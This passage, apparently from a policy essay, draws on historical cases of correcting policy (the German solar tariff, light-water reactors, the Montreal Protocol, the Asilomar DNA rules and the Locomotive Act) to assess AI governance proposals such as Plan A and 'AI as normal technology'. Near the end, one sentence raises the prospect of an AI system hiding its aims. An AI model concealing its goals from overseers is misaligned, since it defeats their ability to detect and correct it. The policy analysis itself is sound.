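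The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone agrees that A is worth 10 points at first and B is worth 8, but each adopter would add 0.1 points to A or 0.2 to B. Everyone sensibly chooses A. After 100 adopters, A is worth 20 points and B is still worth 8 because nobody has used it, but B would have been worth 28 if the same people had chosen it.

At the start, a government could make up the difference by subsidising ten adopters of B, at a total cost of 11 points. After 100 people have adopted A, it has to subsidise 60 adopters at a cost of 366 points, and offering the first of them less than 12 points achieves nothing. Arthur adds that a subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winner, so governments will find it difficult to keep both in use. He suggests they might instead pay people to explore promising but less popular technologies.

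Technologies become more valuable with use, partly because manufacturers learn from experience and some products work better when other people have them too. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit from using the same track gauge as their neighbours. Expectations can have a similar effect, since buyers avoid a technology they think others will abandon. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that even rational expectations can make lock-in more likely.

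Not every technology behaves like this. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams, so it tends to share the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if both stop improving before either is far enough ahead. It is also hard to show that a winning technology was inferior. Arthur considered the QWERTY keyboard, his best-known example, clearly inefficient for touch-typing, but the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was much faster.

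### Germany's solar tariff

In 2000 the German parliament passed the Renewable Energy Sources Act, which made grid operators buy solar electricity for 99 pfennigs (about 51 euro cents) a kilowatt-hour and guaranteed that price for twenty years. Two of the main people behind it were Hermann Scheer, a Social Democrat, and Hans-Josef Fell, a Green. Fell had already tried the idea as a councillor in the small Bavarian town of Hammelburg, which agreed in 1993 to pay solar panel owners enough to cover their costs.

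Solar panels were reliable by 2000, and their price had been falling for decades. But their electricity still cost many times as much as coal power, and Germany gets relatively little sun. Nobody knew how much cheaper panels would become, or how soon.

The law's main flaw was that officials had to guess the right price. They planned to reduce the rate for new installations by 5 per cent a year, but after 2008 panel prices fell much faster, so owners could make large profits. From 2010 to 2012 Germans installed more than 7 gigawatts a year, about twice what the government wanted.

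Consumers paid for this through a surcharge on their electricity, which also covered wind and other renewable sources. It rose from 0.2 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2000 to 6.24 cents in 2014, or about €218 a year for a household that used 3,500 kilowatt-hours. In 2004 the environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, had put the cost of supporting renewables at about a euro a month for an average household.

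The law required a progress report every two years, and parliament revised the rates several times. From 2009, the rates fell faster whenever people installed more panels than planned. The rate for a small new roof installation dropped from 57.4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2004 to about 19.5 cents in spring 2012. But owners who already had panels kept their old rate. For roof panels that produce 4,500 kilowatt-hours a year, worth 5 cents each on the wholesale market, consumers pay about €2,360 a year above the market price if the owner connected the panels in 2004, and about €650 if the owner connected them in spring 2012.

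Parliament could have broken its promise to the early owners, but banks had lent them the money because of that promise. If parliament had been free to cut the rate at any time, it would have had to offer a higher one to attract the same investment.

The price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent between 2009 and 2020, but Germany was only partly responsible. Japan had subsidised solar power earlier, and Chinese manufacturers built most of the new factories. Wright's law gives a rough idea of Germany's share. By the end of 2010, Germany had installed about 18 of the world's 40 gigawatts. If each doubling of output cuts the price by 20 per cent, and other countries had bought the same amount without Germany, panels would have cost about 20 per cent more that year. The other countries would have reached 40 gigawatts without Germany by the end of 2011.

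On this calculation, Germany brought cheap solar power forward by only about a year. The true figure is probably several years, because other countries copied the German law and Chinese companies expanded partly to supply German customers. German consumers paid for a benefit that went largely to people elsewhere. That may have been good for the world, but politicians had not presented the policy that way.

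The tariff created a large group of panel owners and installers who resisted cuts to it. It did less for German manufacturers, because it paid for electricity regardless of where the panels were made. Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012 after cheaper Chinese products took much of its market.

### Light-water reactors

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its fuel and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The American naval officer Hyman Rickover chose this type for submarines because it was compact and engineers already understood water well. His first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, began sailing under nuclear power in January 1955.

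The American government also wanted a civilian power station quickly and gave Rickover the job. He adapted a reactor design intended for an aircraft carrier, and the station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in December 1957. Nobody yet knew which kind of reactor would produce the cheapest electricity. Britain and France were building gas-cooled reactors, and Canada was developing one that used heavy water. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, light water was not the obvious choice in the early years, when gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

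Government money gave the American programme a strong start. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) reports that the Atomic Energy Commission conducted about 20 per cent of all federal research and development just after the war, and spent an average of around 40 per cent of its research budget on power reactors. If that average held in the early years, about 8 per cent of all federal research money went on power reactors. The government also capped the industry's liability for accidents. The department estimates that up to 2005 this cap was worth at least as much as the commission's whole civilian reactor research budget from 1954 to 1972, though it calls the figure highly uncertain.

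Cowan (1990) argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that light water reactors came to dominate largely because they were adopted early and the navy invested heavily in developing them, although he considered them inferior to other types. In Arthur's model, the navy would be the buyer that takes the first 21 units. The navy needed a small engine for submarines and would pay a lot for one, whereas an electricity company has plenty of space and cares about cost.

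The design also became harder to manage as companies built larger versions. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a big reactor that loses its cooling water can melt down, as reactors did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Some gas-cooled designs heat up more slowly and give operators more time to respond.

It is much less certain whether another type would have been better overall. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors, and its Dungeness B station, ordered in 1965, did not generate power until 1983. France abandoned its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and then quickly built many light-water reactors. These outcomes do not settle which design was better, because by 1969 light water had already had many more years of investment and operating experience. Nobody can now compare the reactors that equal investment would have produced, so Cowan's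 account of why light water won is better supported than his judgement that it was inferior.

After Three Mile Island, regulators required owners to improve their existing plants. But no law set a date for reconsidering the type of reactor, and no agency had the job of doing so. By then, factories, fuel suppliers, trained operators and safety rules were all suited to light-water reactors. A gas-cooled station at Fort St. Vrain in Colorado had repeated technical problems and closed in 1989 after about ten years. An American company trying again would have had to solve such problems with far less help than Rickover received.

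### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases would drift into the stratosphere, release chlorine and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply each spring, which no model had predicted.

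Researchers disagreed about whether the ozone hole was caused by chlorine, solar activity, or winds moving the ozone elsewhere. The flights that largely settled the question were still under way when governments met in Montreal. On 16 September 1987, the day the conference adopted the treaty, a research aircraft over Antarctica measured a drop in ozone where a chlorine compound became abundant. The negotiators had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their case and relied on models of slow, worldwide ozone loss, which were also uncertain.

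Mostafa Tolba, head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), convened the conference and pressed governments to agree. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) lists 55 participating states. Observers included Greenpeace and the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group. The United States had argued for an eventual cut of about 95 per cent, while the European Community preferred little more than a freeze.

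The original Montreal Protocol, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), froze each country's consumption of CFCs at its 1986 level, then required a 20 per cent cut from July 1993 and a 50 per cent cut from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. The parties (the countries that had joined) could cancel the 50 per cent cut by a two-thirds vote if those in favour also accounted for two-thirds of consumption. An earlier UNEP draft had left open whether this cut would be due in eight or ten years, and would have let countries with only half of world consumption cancel it.

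A 50 per cent cut in CFCs was too small to protect the ozone layer. One of the main CFCs stays in the atmosphere for about a century, so about 1 per cent of it disappears each year. In the mid-1980s the amount in the air was growing by about 4 per cent a year, so annual emissions equalled about 5 per cent of what was already there. Halving emissions to 2.5 per cent would still have added more than the atmosphere removed. The amount would have kept rising towards two and a half times its starting level. Stopping the increase would have taken a cut of about 80 per cent.

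The treaty included a process for correcting its controls. Article 6 required the parties to assess them in 1990 and at least every four years after that, using reports from panels of experts. Under Article 2(9), the parties could use those assessments to tighten the limits on any substance the treaty already covered. A country had to circulate its proposal six months before the meeting. If the parties could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of all parties' consumption of the controlled substances could decide. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments. It normally took effect six months after the parties received formal notice.

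The parties used this power at their second meeting, in London. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they agreed on new limits on 29 June 1990, which took effect on 7 March 1991. They tightened the limits again in Copenhagen in 1992. The table compares the original schedule for developed countries with the one in the current text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

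| From | Limit in the 1987 text (per cent of 1986 consumption) | Limit after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100 | 100 |
| July 1993 | 80 | 100 |
| January 1994 | 80 | 25 |
| January 1996 | 80 | 0, except for essential uses |
| July 1998 | 50 | 0, except for essential uses |

The new schedule dropped the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993 but required a much larger one six months later. Between July 1993 and the end of 2005, the original limits would have let a developed country consume a total of 7.75 times its 1986 amount, while the adjusted limits allowed a total about equal to its 1986 amount.

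UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The parties also changed the voting rule. A last-resort vote now needs two-thirds of all parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Under the original rule, a few countries that used a lot of CFCs could have blocked any change.

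Adding a new substance is slower, because it requires an amendment that binds only the countries that ratify it. The London meeting's adjustments took about eight months to come into force, while its amendment, which added carbon tetrachloride and other chemicals, took about 26.

The parties had to amend the treaty again to deal with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the 2016 amendment restricting HFCs will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

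Corrections can also introduce mistakes. The 1987 text counted all production of a controlled chemical except what was later destroyed. A later amendment also excluded feedstocks, which are chemicals that companies use up entirely in making other products. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), officials expected feedstock use to decline and only 0.5 per cent to escape. Reported use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and the original leakage estimate had been right. At current rates, these leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone layer outside the polar regions by about seven years.

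Scientists have kept to the review schedule, most recently with NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The parties have phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. But the feedstock exemption remains, because a review only informs the parties, who still have to agree to act.

The interests of chemical companies helped the treaty. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and several could also make substitutes. Once the parties had set a limit, those companies had a reason to support stricter limits, which would create a market for the substitutes. The treaty also banned imports of CFCs from countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a financial reason to join.

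### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 150 people, most of them scientists, then met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

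They had almost no evidence about the danger, since nobody had fallen ill and few people had done the experiments. They guessed how risky each experiment was and matched each level of risk to a level of containment. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this scheme into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The riskiest permitted work required sealed laboratories, and some experiments required bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments.

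With hindsight, the rules for most experiments were too strict. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Two years later, researchers inserted the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The original guidelines had discouraged this kind of experiment, and the researchers had to do it under the strictest containment.

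The rules also had gaps. They applied only to institutions that received NIH money, so companies could ignore them, though most said they would comply. The Asilomar meeting had largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

The guidelines influenced which methods scientists used. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard group that wanted to use the natural human gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. Genentech, a new Californian company, succeeded first. It used DNA that its partners had made chemically, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. Genentech's method had other advantages, so the rules may not have decided the race, but they slowed the rival approach.

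The NIH corrected the guidelines quickly. It could revise them itself, on the advice of a committee that met several times a year, and it relaxed them substantially starting in January 1979. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval. Congress had considered several bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If it had, changing the rules would have required a new law.

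Almost everyone involved wanted looser rules, since the scientists who advised the NIH came from the same profession as those who had to follow the rules. Decades of safe use suggest they were right about ordinary experiments. But the episode does not show that the same system would have tightened the rules as quickly if the experiments had proved dangerous.

### Britain's Locomotive Act

In the 1860s steam-powered traction engines were beginning to appear on British roads. They damaged road surfaces and bridges, frightened horses and sometimes threw out sparks. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited them to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of at least three for each engine, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

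Horse owners and the local bodies that maintained the roads had good reasons to want restrictions. People have often blamed railway companies too, though it is unclear how much influence the companies had. An 1861 law had allowed 10 miles an hour, so Parliament made the rules stricter after only four years.

The Act's main fault was that it treated every self-propelled vehicle as a heavy engine. This did little harm at first, because light vehicles were rare and unreliable, but it mattered much more after Karl Benz patented his petrol-driven car in Germany in 1886. A British driver who obeyed the law would have needed two other people and twelve and a half hours to travel 50 miles. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 exempted vehicles under three tons from the old rules and allowed speeds of up to 14 miles an hour. Officials immediately reduced the limit to 12, but one person could still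 make the same journey in just over four hours.

Parliament could have changed the law sooner. It had passed the Act for a limited period, then kept extending it along with other expiring laws. In 1878 it dropped the national requirement for a red flag but still required someone to walk ahead, though only by 20 yards. Extending the law took less effort than rewriting it, and no panel of experts had to report on whether the restrictions still made sense, so the expiry date did not lead to a proper review.

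There were also few people to demand a change. Repeal would mainly have benefited motorists and car manufacturers, and Britain had hardly any of either, partly because of the law. Wealthy enthusiasts such as Sir David Salomons, who organised an exhibition of motor vehicles in 1895, eventually campaigned for reform, but by then French and German companies had been selling cars for several years.

The delay probably deprived British manufacturers of up to a decade of experience, though good railways and a smaller market for cars may also have held them back. The Act is less likely to have determined what powered the car. Arthur describes steam, electricity and petrol as competitors in the 1890s, and suggests that petrol gained its decisive advantage in North America between 1896 and 1898 because one or two designs were temporarily better. The British restrictions had discouraged steam carriages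 for thirty years, but petrol also won in countries without such a law.

### Why some policies were easier to correct

These five cases show how policies can be corrected, but not how often they are. Like famous inventors, the cases are well known partly because of how they turned out.

| Policy | Way of adjusting it | Scheduled review | Interests it created | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
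| German solar tariff | New laws, and later automatic cuts, for new installations only | Every two years | Panel owners and installers wanted high rates | Steep cuts from 2009 to 2012 |
| Light-water reactors | None for the choice of reactor type | None | Manufacturers, utilities and trained staff depended on light water | Safety improvements, but no change of type |
| Montreal Protocol | Binding vote to tighten existing limits | At least every four years | Makers of substitutes gained from strict limits | Full phase-out agreed after three years |
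| Recombinant DNA guidelines | The NIH could revise them itself | Regular committee meetings | Scientists and companies wanted looser rules | Major relaxation after two and a half years |
| Locomotive Act | New laws | Repeated extensions without an expert review | Few motorists or car makers existed to oppose it | Light vehicles exempted after 31 years |

The two fastest corrections had both a simple procedure for making changes and regular expert advice. The procedure mattered most for the Montreal Protocol, because changing a treaty normally requires each government's consent. A national parliament can amend its own laws by an ordinary vote, so an adjustment clause helps it less. Britain's Parliament always had the power to exempt light vehicles but had no reason to spend time on them.

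In both fast cases, however, the best-organised groups also wanted the change. Makers of substitutes favoured stricter limits on CFCs, and scientists favoured looser rules for their experiments. We therefore can't tell how much of the speed came from the procedure rather than the lack of strong opposition. In the worked example on timing, powerful opponents would have the same effect as a high cost of repeal.

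The solar tariff is the best test of whether a policy can be corrected despite organised opposition. Parliament cut the rate for new rooftop systems by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2012, although installers and their employees protested and several state governments tried to soften the cuts. It did not change existing owners' contracts, so some consumers were still paying the 2004 rate for their neighbours' electricity twenty years later.

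## What each account implies for AI policy

Germany's solar law and the Montreal Protocol both began as flawed plans that a few determined people pushed through, and governments then gradually improved them. Supporters of either account of technological change can therefore cite them as evidence. Each account can also support different approaches to AI policy. Someone who thinks determined individuals matter may want governments to commit to a plan now, or may fear the lasting damage one bad plan could do. Someone who thinks change is gradual may conclude that there is time to wait, or that policy should start early and improve step by step.

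### Committing to a plan now

The most detailed recent plan is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. In an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, the group predicted that a race between AI companies would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario, Plan A, describes what they think should happen instead. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, by about 2030 if nobody intervenes, and want to delay it until 2040.

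Plan A depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Neither would slow down alone, for fear of being overtaken, so they would slow down together. Each would regulate its own companies and let the other check what its data centres were doing. According to *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), they would set a common limit on how capable AI could be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as able as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write the scenario, adds that the agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, because such deals tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026.

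In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo reduced the plan to four principles. Governments should buy time, make companies publish their research, spread AI widely, and keep the progress reversible. Reversibility is included because computing capacity would keep growing during the agreement. If the deal broke down, a new race would be faster than the first, so the two countries would destroy the data centres they had built since signing.

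The group puts the chance that something like Plan A will happen at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it was worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. When Semafor asked him, in *View*, whether a more optimistic message would sell better, he replied that the aim was careful analysis and that he hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into something compelling. He also expects an American president to panic about AI one day and, according to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, wants ideas like Plan A to be part of public debate by then.

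Alexander defends the plan in the same way, citing the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1982 that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people then do depends on the ideas that are "lying around". For example, Friedman argued for floating exchange rates in 1953, and governments adopted them twenty years later, when the system of fixed rates broke down. But other economists had made the same case, and nobody keeps a list of the plans that were ready for a crisis and went unused.

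Friedman's argument is a reason to write plans, not to commit to one. It works best if a frightened government has several good plans to compare. Alexander seems to accept this, since he describes Plan A as a floor, a standard any rival proposal should have to beat.

The value of publishing the scenario also depends on how much it changes the odds of adoption. Kokotajlo thinks that a catastrophe is more likely than not under current conditions, and puts the risk under Plan A at about 15 per cent. If the risk without the plan is 50 per cent, adopting it would cut the risk by 35 percentage points. If publishing the scenario raised the chance of adoption from 9 to 10 per cent, it would cut the overall risk by 0.35 points, or about one chance in 300. That would easily justify a year's work by six people, given the scale of the catastrophe. The same calculation wouldn't justify a government in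 adopting the plan, because a government would also have to accept the plan's drawbacks if the danger is not real.

### Whether anyone would agree to it

Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and self-interest. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the more specific criticism that the scenario has no procedure for settling disputes. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had a voting rule from the start. When American and Chinese regulators in the scenario disagree about a risky line of research in 2031, the two presidents shout at each other by phone until they reach a bargain. Each country could by then cripple the other's computing industry, so a cautious official in Washington or Beijing would want to know the rules for disputes before signing.

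The same essay argues that China probably would not think it needed a deal. Its AI models are perhaps eight months behind America's, but it leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and a country that believes it is rising has little reason to accept inspections to avoid defeat. Kokotajlo replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want an agreement, because the side falling behind gains most from one. He also thinks even a deal with no fixed procedure would be better than an unregulated race.

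His first answer is reasonable, though it requires the side that is behind to realise that it is behind, and the side that is ahead to agree despite its lead. He has since moved towards a less demanding first step. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies largely build on American progress.

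Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), answers the charge of political naivety by pointing to the Covid pandemic. In January 2020, hardly anyone expected the American government to hand out trillions of dollars or close most workplaces, but within three months it had done both. The pandemic shows how quickly a crisis can change politics within a country, but it also worsened relations between the United States and China, so it gives less reason for optimism about diplomacy.

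Other critics reject the premise. Timothy Lee, a journalist whom Mowshowitz quotes, finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to begin. He sees a wide gap between people who think superintelligence would be close to all-powerful and people like himself who don't. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but he agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A, because it would then have real drawbacks and no real benefits. Historical evidence about inventors can't settle this disagreement, because the persistence of someone like Cyrus Field doesn't show whether AI will soon be able to replace AI researchers.

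### When one bad plan does lasting damage

If a few people can change the course of a technology, they can also send it in a bad direction. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, makes this argument against Plan A. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, written by the team behind the plan, quotes him at length. He distrusts any step-by-step plan that covers a whole economy, and thinks that the worst horrors of the past came more often from the state than from commerce. He therefore thinks it would be dangerous to build new systems for controlling research and computing, whoever controlled them at first. Except for a few risks such as biological weapons, he prefers that societies proceed by trial and error, as they usually do.

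The group replies that Plan A would allow more muddling through, since it gives people ten years to experiment, whereas a race might give them a few months. It also says the American president already has great power over AI companies and can, for example, commandeer them under the Defense Production Act or block their exports. Plan A would let the public and other governments see what the president can already see, and would help more companies and countries catch up with the leaders.

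That is a good answer to the claim that Plan A would put a single authority in charge of AI, but a weaker one to concerns about surveillance. If most work passes through AI, a government that can inspect data centres may be able to read much of what its citizens write, plan and ask. Plan A includes privacy protections for some customers, but they are easy to remove. Each country would watch for cheating by the other, but neither would have much reason to object if both governments quietly dropped the privacy rules. Kokotajlo responds that the plan would still work if much more AI use were private, and that the alternatives are no safer.

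History gives some support to both sides. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped to bring about the FBI's surveillance powers, which lasted. To restrict encryption software, the American government imposed export controls, proposed giving the state a way into private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of one programmer. Courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Software companies and their customers had strong reasons to fight the encryption rules, whereas the people under surveillance were scattered and often didn't know they were being watched. Bad policies seem to last longest when the people they harm are poorly organised, much as early solar contracts lasted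 at the expense of ordinary electricity customers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that restrictions on AI would tend to grow. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep powerful AI from most people would have to extend its controls from chips to published models, then to paid access, and perhaps to researchers' movements. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

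Fear of bad plans isn't a reason for governments to do nothing, however, because change-makers also run companies. If no government acts, the heads of a few laboratories will decide what values their systems have and how fast to build the next ones. Someone who worries about powerful individuals should worry about them too. The argument is more useful as a guide to how governments should write their rules, which need a narrow purpose, an expiry date and someone outside the executive who can stop them. Publishing research, one part of Plan A, fails this test despite the plan's fourth principle, because it can't be undone in the way that a data centre can be demolished.

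### Whether gradual change leaves time to wait

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will change society slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. They call AI "normal" because they think people can remain in control of it and that its effects, though important, will take decades. They expect this delay because a better model has little effect until companies build products with it, people learn to use them and organisations change how they work.

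Their main example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric one and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after Edison's first power station, once engineers had redesigned factories around production lines and managers had changed how they hired and trained workers. AI may be following the same course. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown since then.

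Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Such failures give hospitals good reason to be cautious.

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives reasons for governments to wait as well. He asks what anyone could have learned about making Claude Mythos safe if AI companies had paused in 2023, when Mythos, a far more capable Anthropic model, did not exist. He adds that safety has improved along with capability because customers want AI they can control, and he opposes large sacrifices until both the risks and the remedies are clear. Larsen replied that Plan A would let AI reach the level of the best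 human experts before pausing, so researchers would have advanced systems to study.

Tabarrok is right that a pause produces little information if the dangerous system does not yet exist, which is also why Gans's model supports learning from use. This is a reason not to stop development early, but a government can still require reports, train inspectors or protect hospitals in the meantime.

Slow adoption does not slow every kind of harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use AI to break into a company without first reorganising how an organisation works. They predict slow change in jobs and economic growth, but their confidence about attacks rests on a separate argument, that defenders can use the same tools. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the prediction but doubts the argument about defenders. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, his *The Big Question Lurking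 Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) concludes that AI's economic effects have been normal so far but its dangers are not.

Even gradual growth in a technology's use can be too fast for legislators. Suppose the share of companies using a risky AI product doubles every two years, and a government needs four years to pass a law and start enforcing it. If legislators begin when 5 per cent of companies use the product, the law takes effect when 20 per cent do. If they wait until 20 per cent use it, the law takes effect at 80 per cent, when companies have much more to lose from the law.

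Narayanan made the condition behind his forecast more explicit in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He said that the framework holds unless there is a future discontinuity, such as AI systems beginning to design much better successors. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect it to put everyone out of work at once, because a new cancer drug, for example, would still need years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, *at a glance*, also includes early evidence from August 2026 that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, so the next few years should largely settle the disagreement.

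Part of Narayanan's July talk already looks too cautious. He said language models seemed nowhere near the great moments of insight in human science. By the end of October, OpenAI's systems had produced the Navier–Stokes proof and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis described earlier. Narayanan had predicted faster progress on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof, so these results are weaker evidence against his view of medicine or law. But they do weaken the case for waiting because AI lacks some ability, since that ability may arrive quickly.

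### Starting early and improving by steps

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building resilience now, which means preparing society to limit the damage from AI, whatever its source, and to recover from it. They prefer this to what they call nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. If those controls fail once, perhaps because someone steals a model or finds a cheaper way to train one, a society that has relied on them has no other defence. The controls also leave fewer companies in the market, so many products share the same weaknesses.

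Computer security is their strongest precedent. When worms began to spread across the internet, teenagers could shut down major websites, and for a while attackers had a clear advantage. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, fixing them faster, and improving their browsers and operating systems, and governments did not restrict computers. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet on balance they have helped defenders, who know their own systems best. To guard against biological attacks, governments could check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would work whether or not the attacker used AI.

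Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to treat better evidence as a policy goal in its own right, by requiring companies to report harmful incidents, protecting whistleblowers and paying for research on how criminals use AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that institutions will have to react quickly to effects that nobody can foresee. Their approach resembles Lindblom's muddling through, with more attention to learning from each step.

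Most of these measures are worth having whether AI turns out to be ordinary or extraordinary, but the wide release of open models, whose files anyone can download, is an exception. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because it spreads power and helps defenders. They admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. A government can stop future releases, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, so this policy is much harder to correct than a reporting rule.

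Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that governments have done little to build resilience so far. It needs money from legislatures, cooperation between agencies, and work by hospitals, schools and power companies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They blame the vetoes and procedures that have accumulated in the American government over years. This is a serious weakness in their case, because a policy of small steps protects nobody if the steps aren't taken. Dror's objection to Lindblom also applies, since institutions used to small improvements might respond too slowly if AI suddenly became much more dangerous.

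Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose preparing for stronger action against that danger without taking it yet. They want governments to learn more about how far companies have automated AI research, and to decide in advance what level would pose a severe risk. If a company passed that level, the government would encourage it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that slowing research would do more good than harm, so they look for steps that are cheap or useful even if the danger never appears.

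Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has proposed a similar bargain. Both sides would agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and would take a pause more seriously if enough of them appeared. Both could accept this because sceptics expect no such signs and worriers expect them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour it, since people have passed many supposed red lines in AI with little hesitation. An informal promise among commentators would also lack the legal force of the Montreal Protocol's review dates. Unemployment of 25 per cent is a late signal, and it would not warn of a system that was hiding its aims.

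### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than a hundred experts helped write, calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma. AI's abilities change quickly, while good evidence about its risks takes time to collect. A government may entrench an ineffective rule if it acts on weak evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

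Requiring more evidence can do harm by delaying regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that industries have often demanded more evidence for this purpose. After the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer, tobacco companies kept calling the question open and asking for more research for decades. In the 1980s fossil fuel companies likewise stressed the uncertainties of climate science, although Exxon's own scientists had forecast global warming quite accurately.

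They also argue that the existing evidence about AI is lopsided. Companies know most about their own systems and choose what to disclose, researchers find it easier to measure a model's test scores than its effect on a society, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. A government that acts only on published evidence will therefore tend to neglect risks that companies haven't disclosed or that are hard to measure.

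They propose starting with rules that gather information. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced models, letting independent experts assess them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Such rules need less evidence to justify them because they cost little and will show whether stricter ones are necessary. In the worked example on timing, requiring only reports was the best first step when delay was safe and the full rule was hard to repeal.

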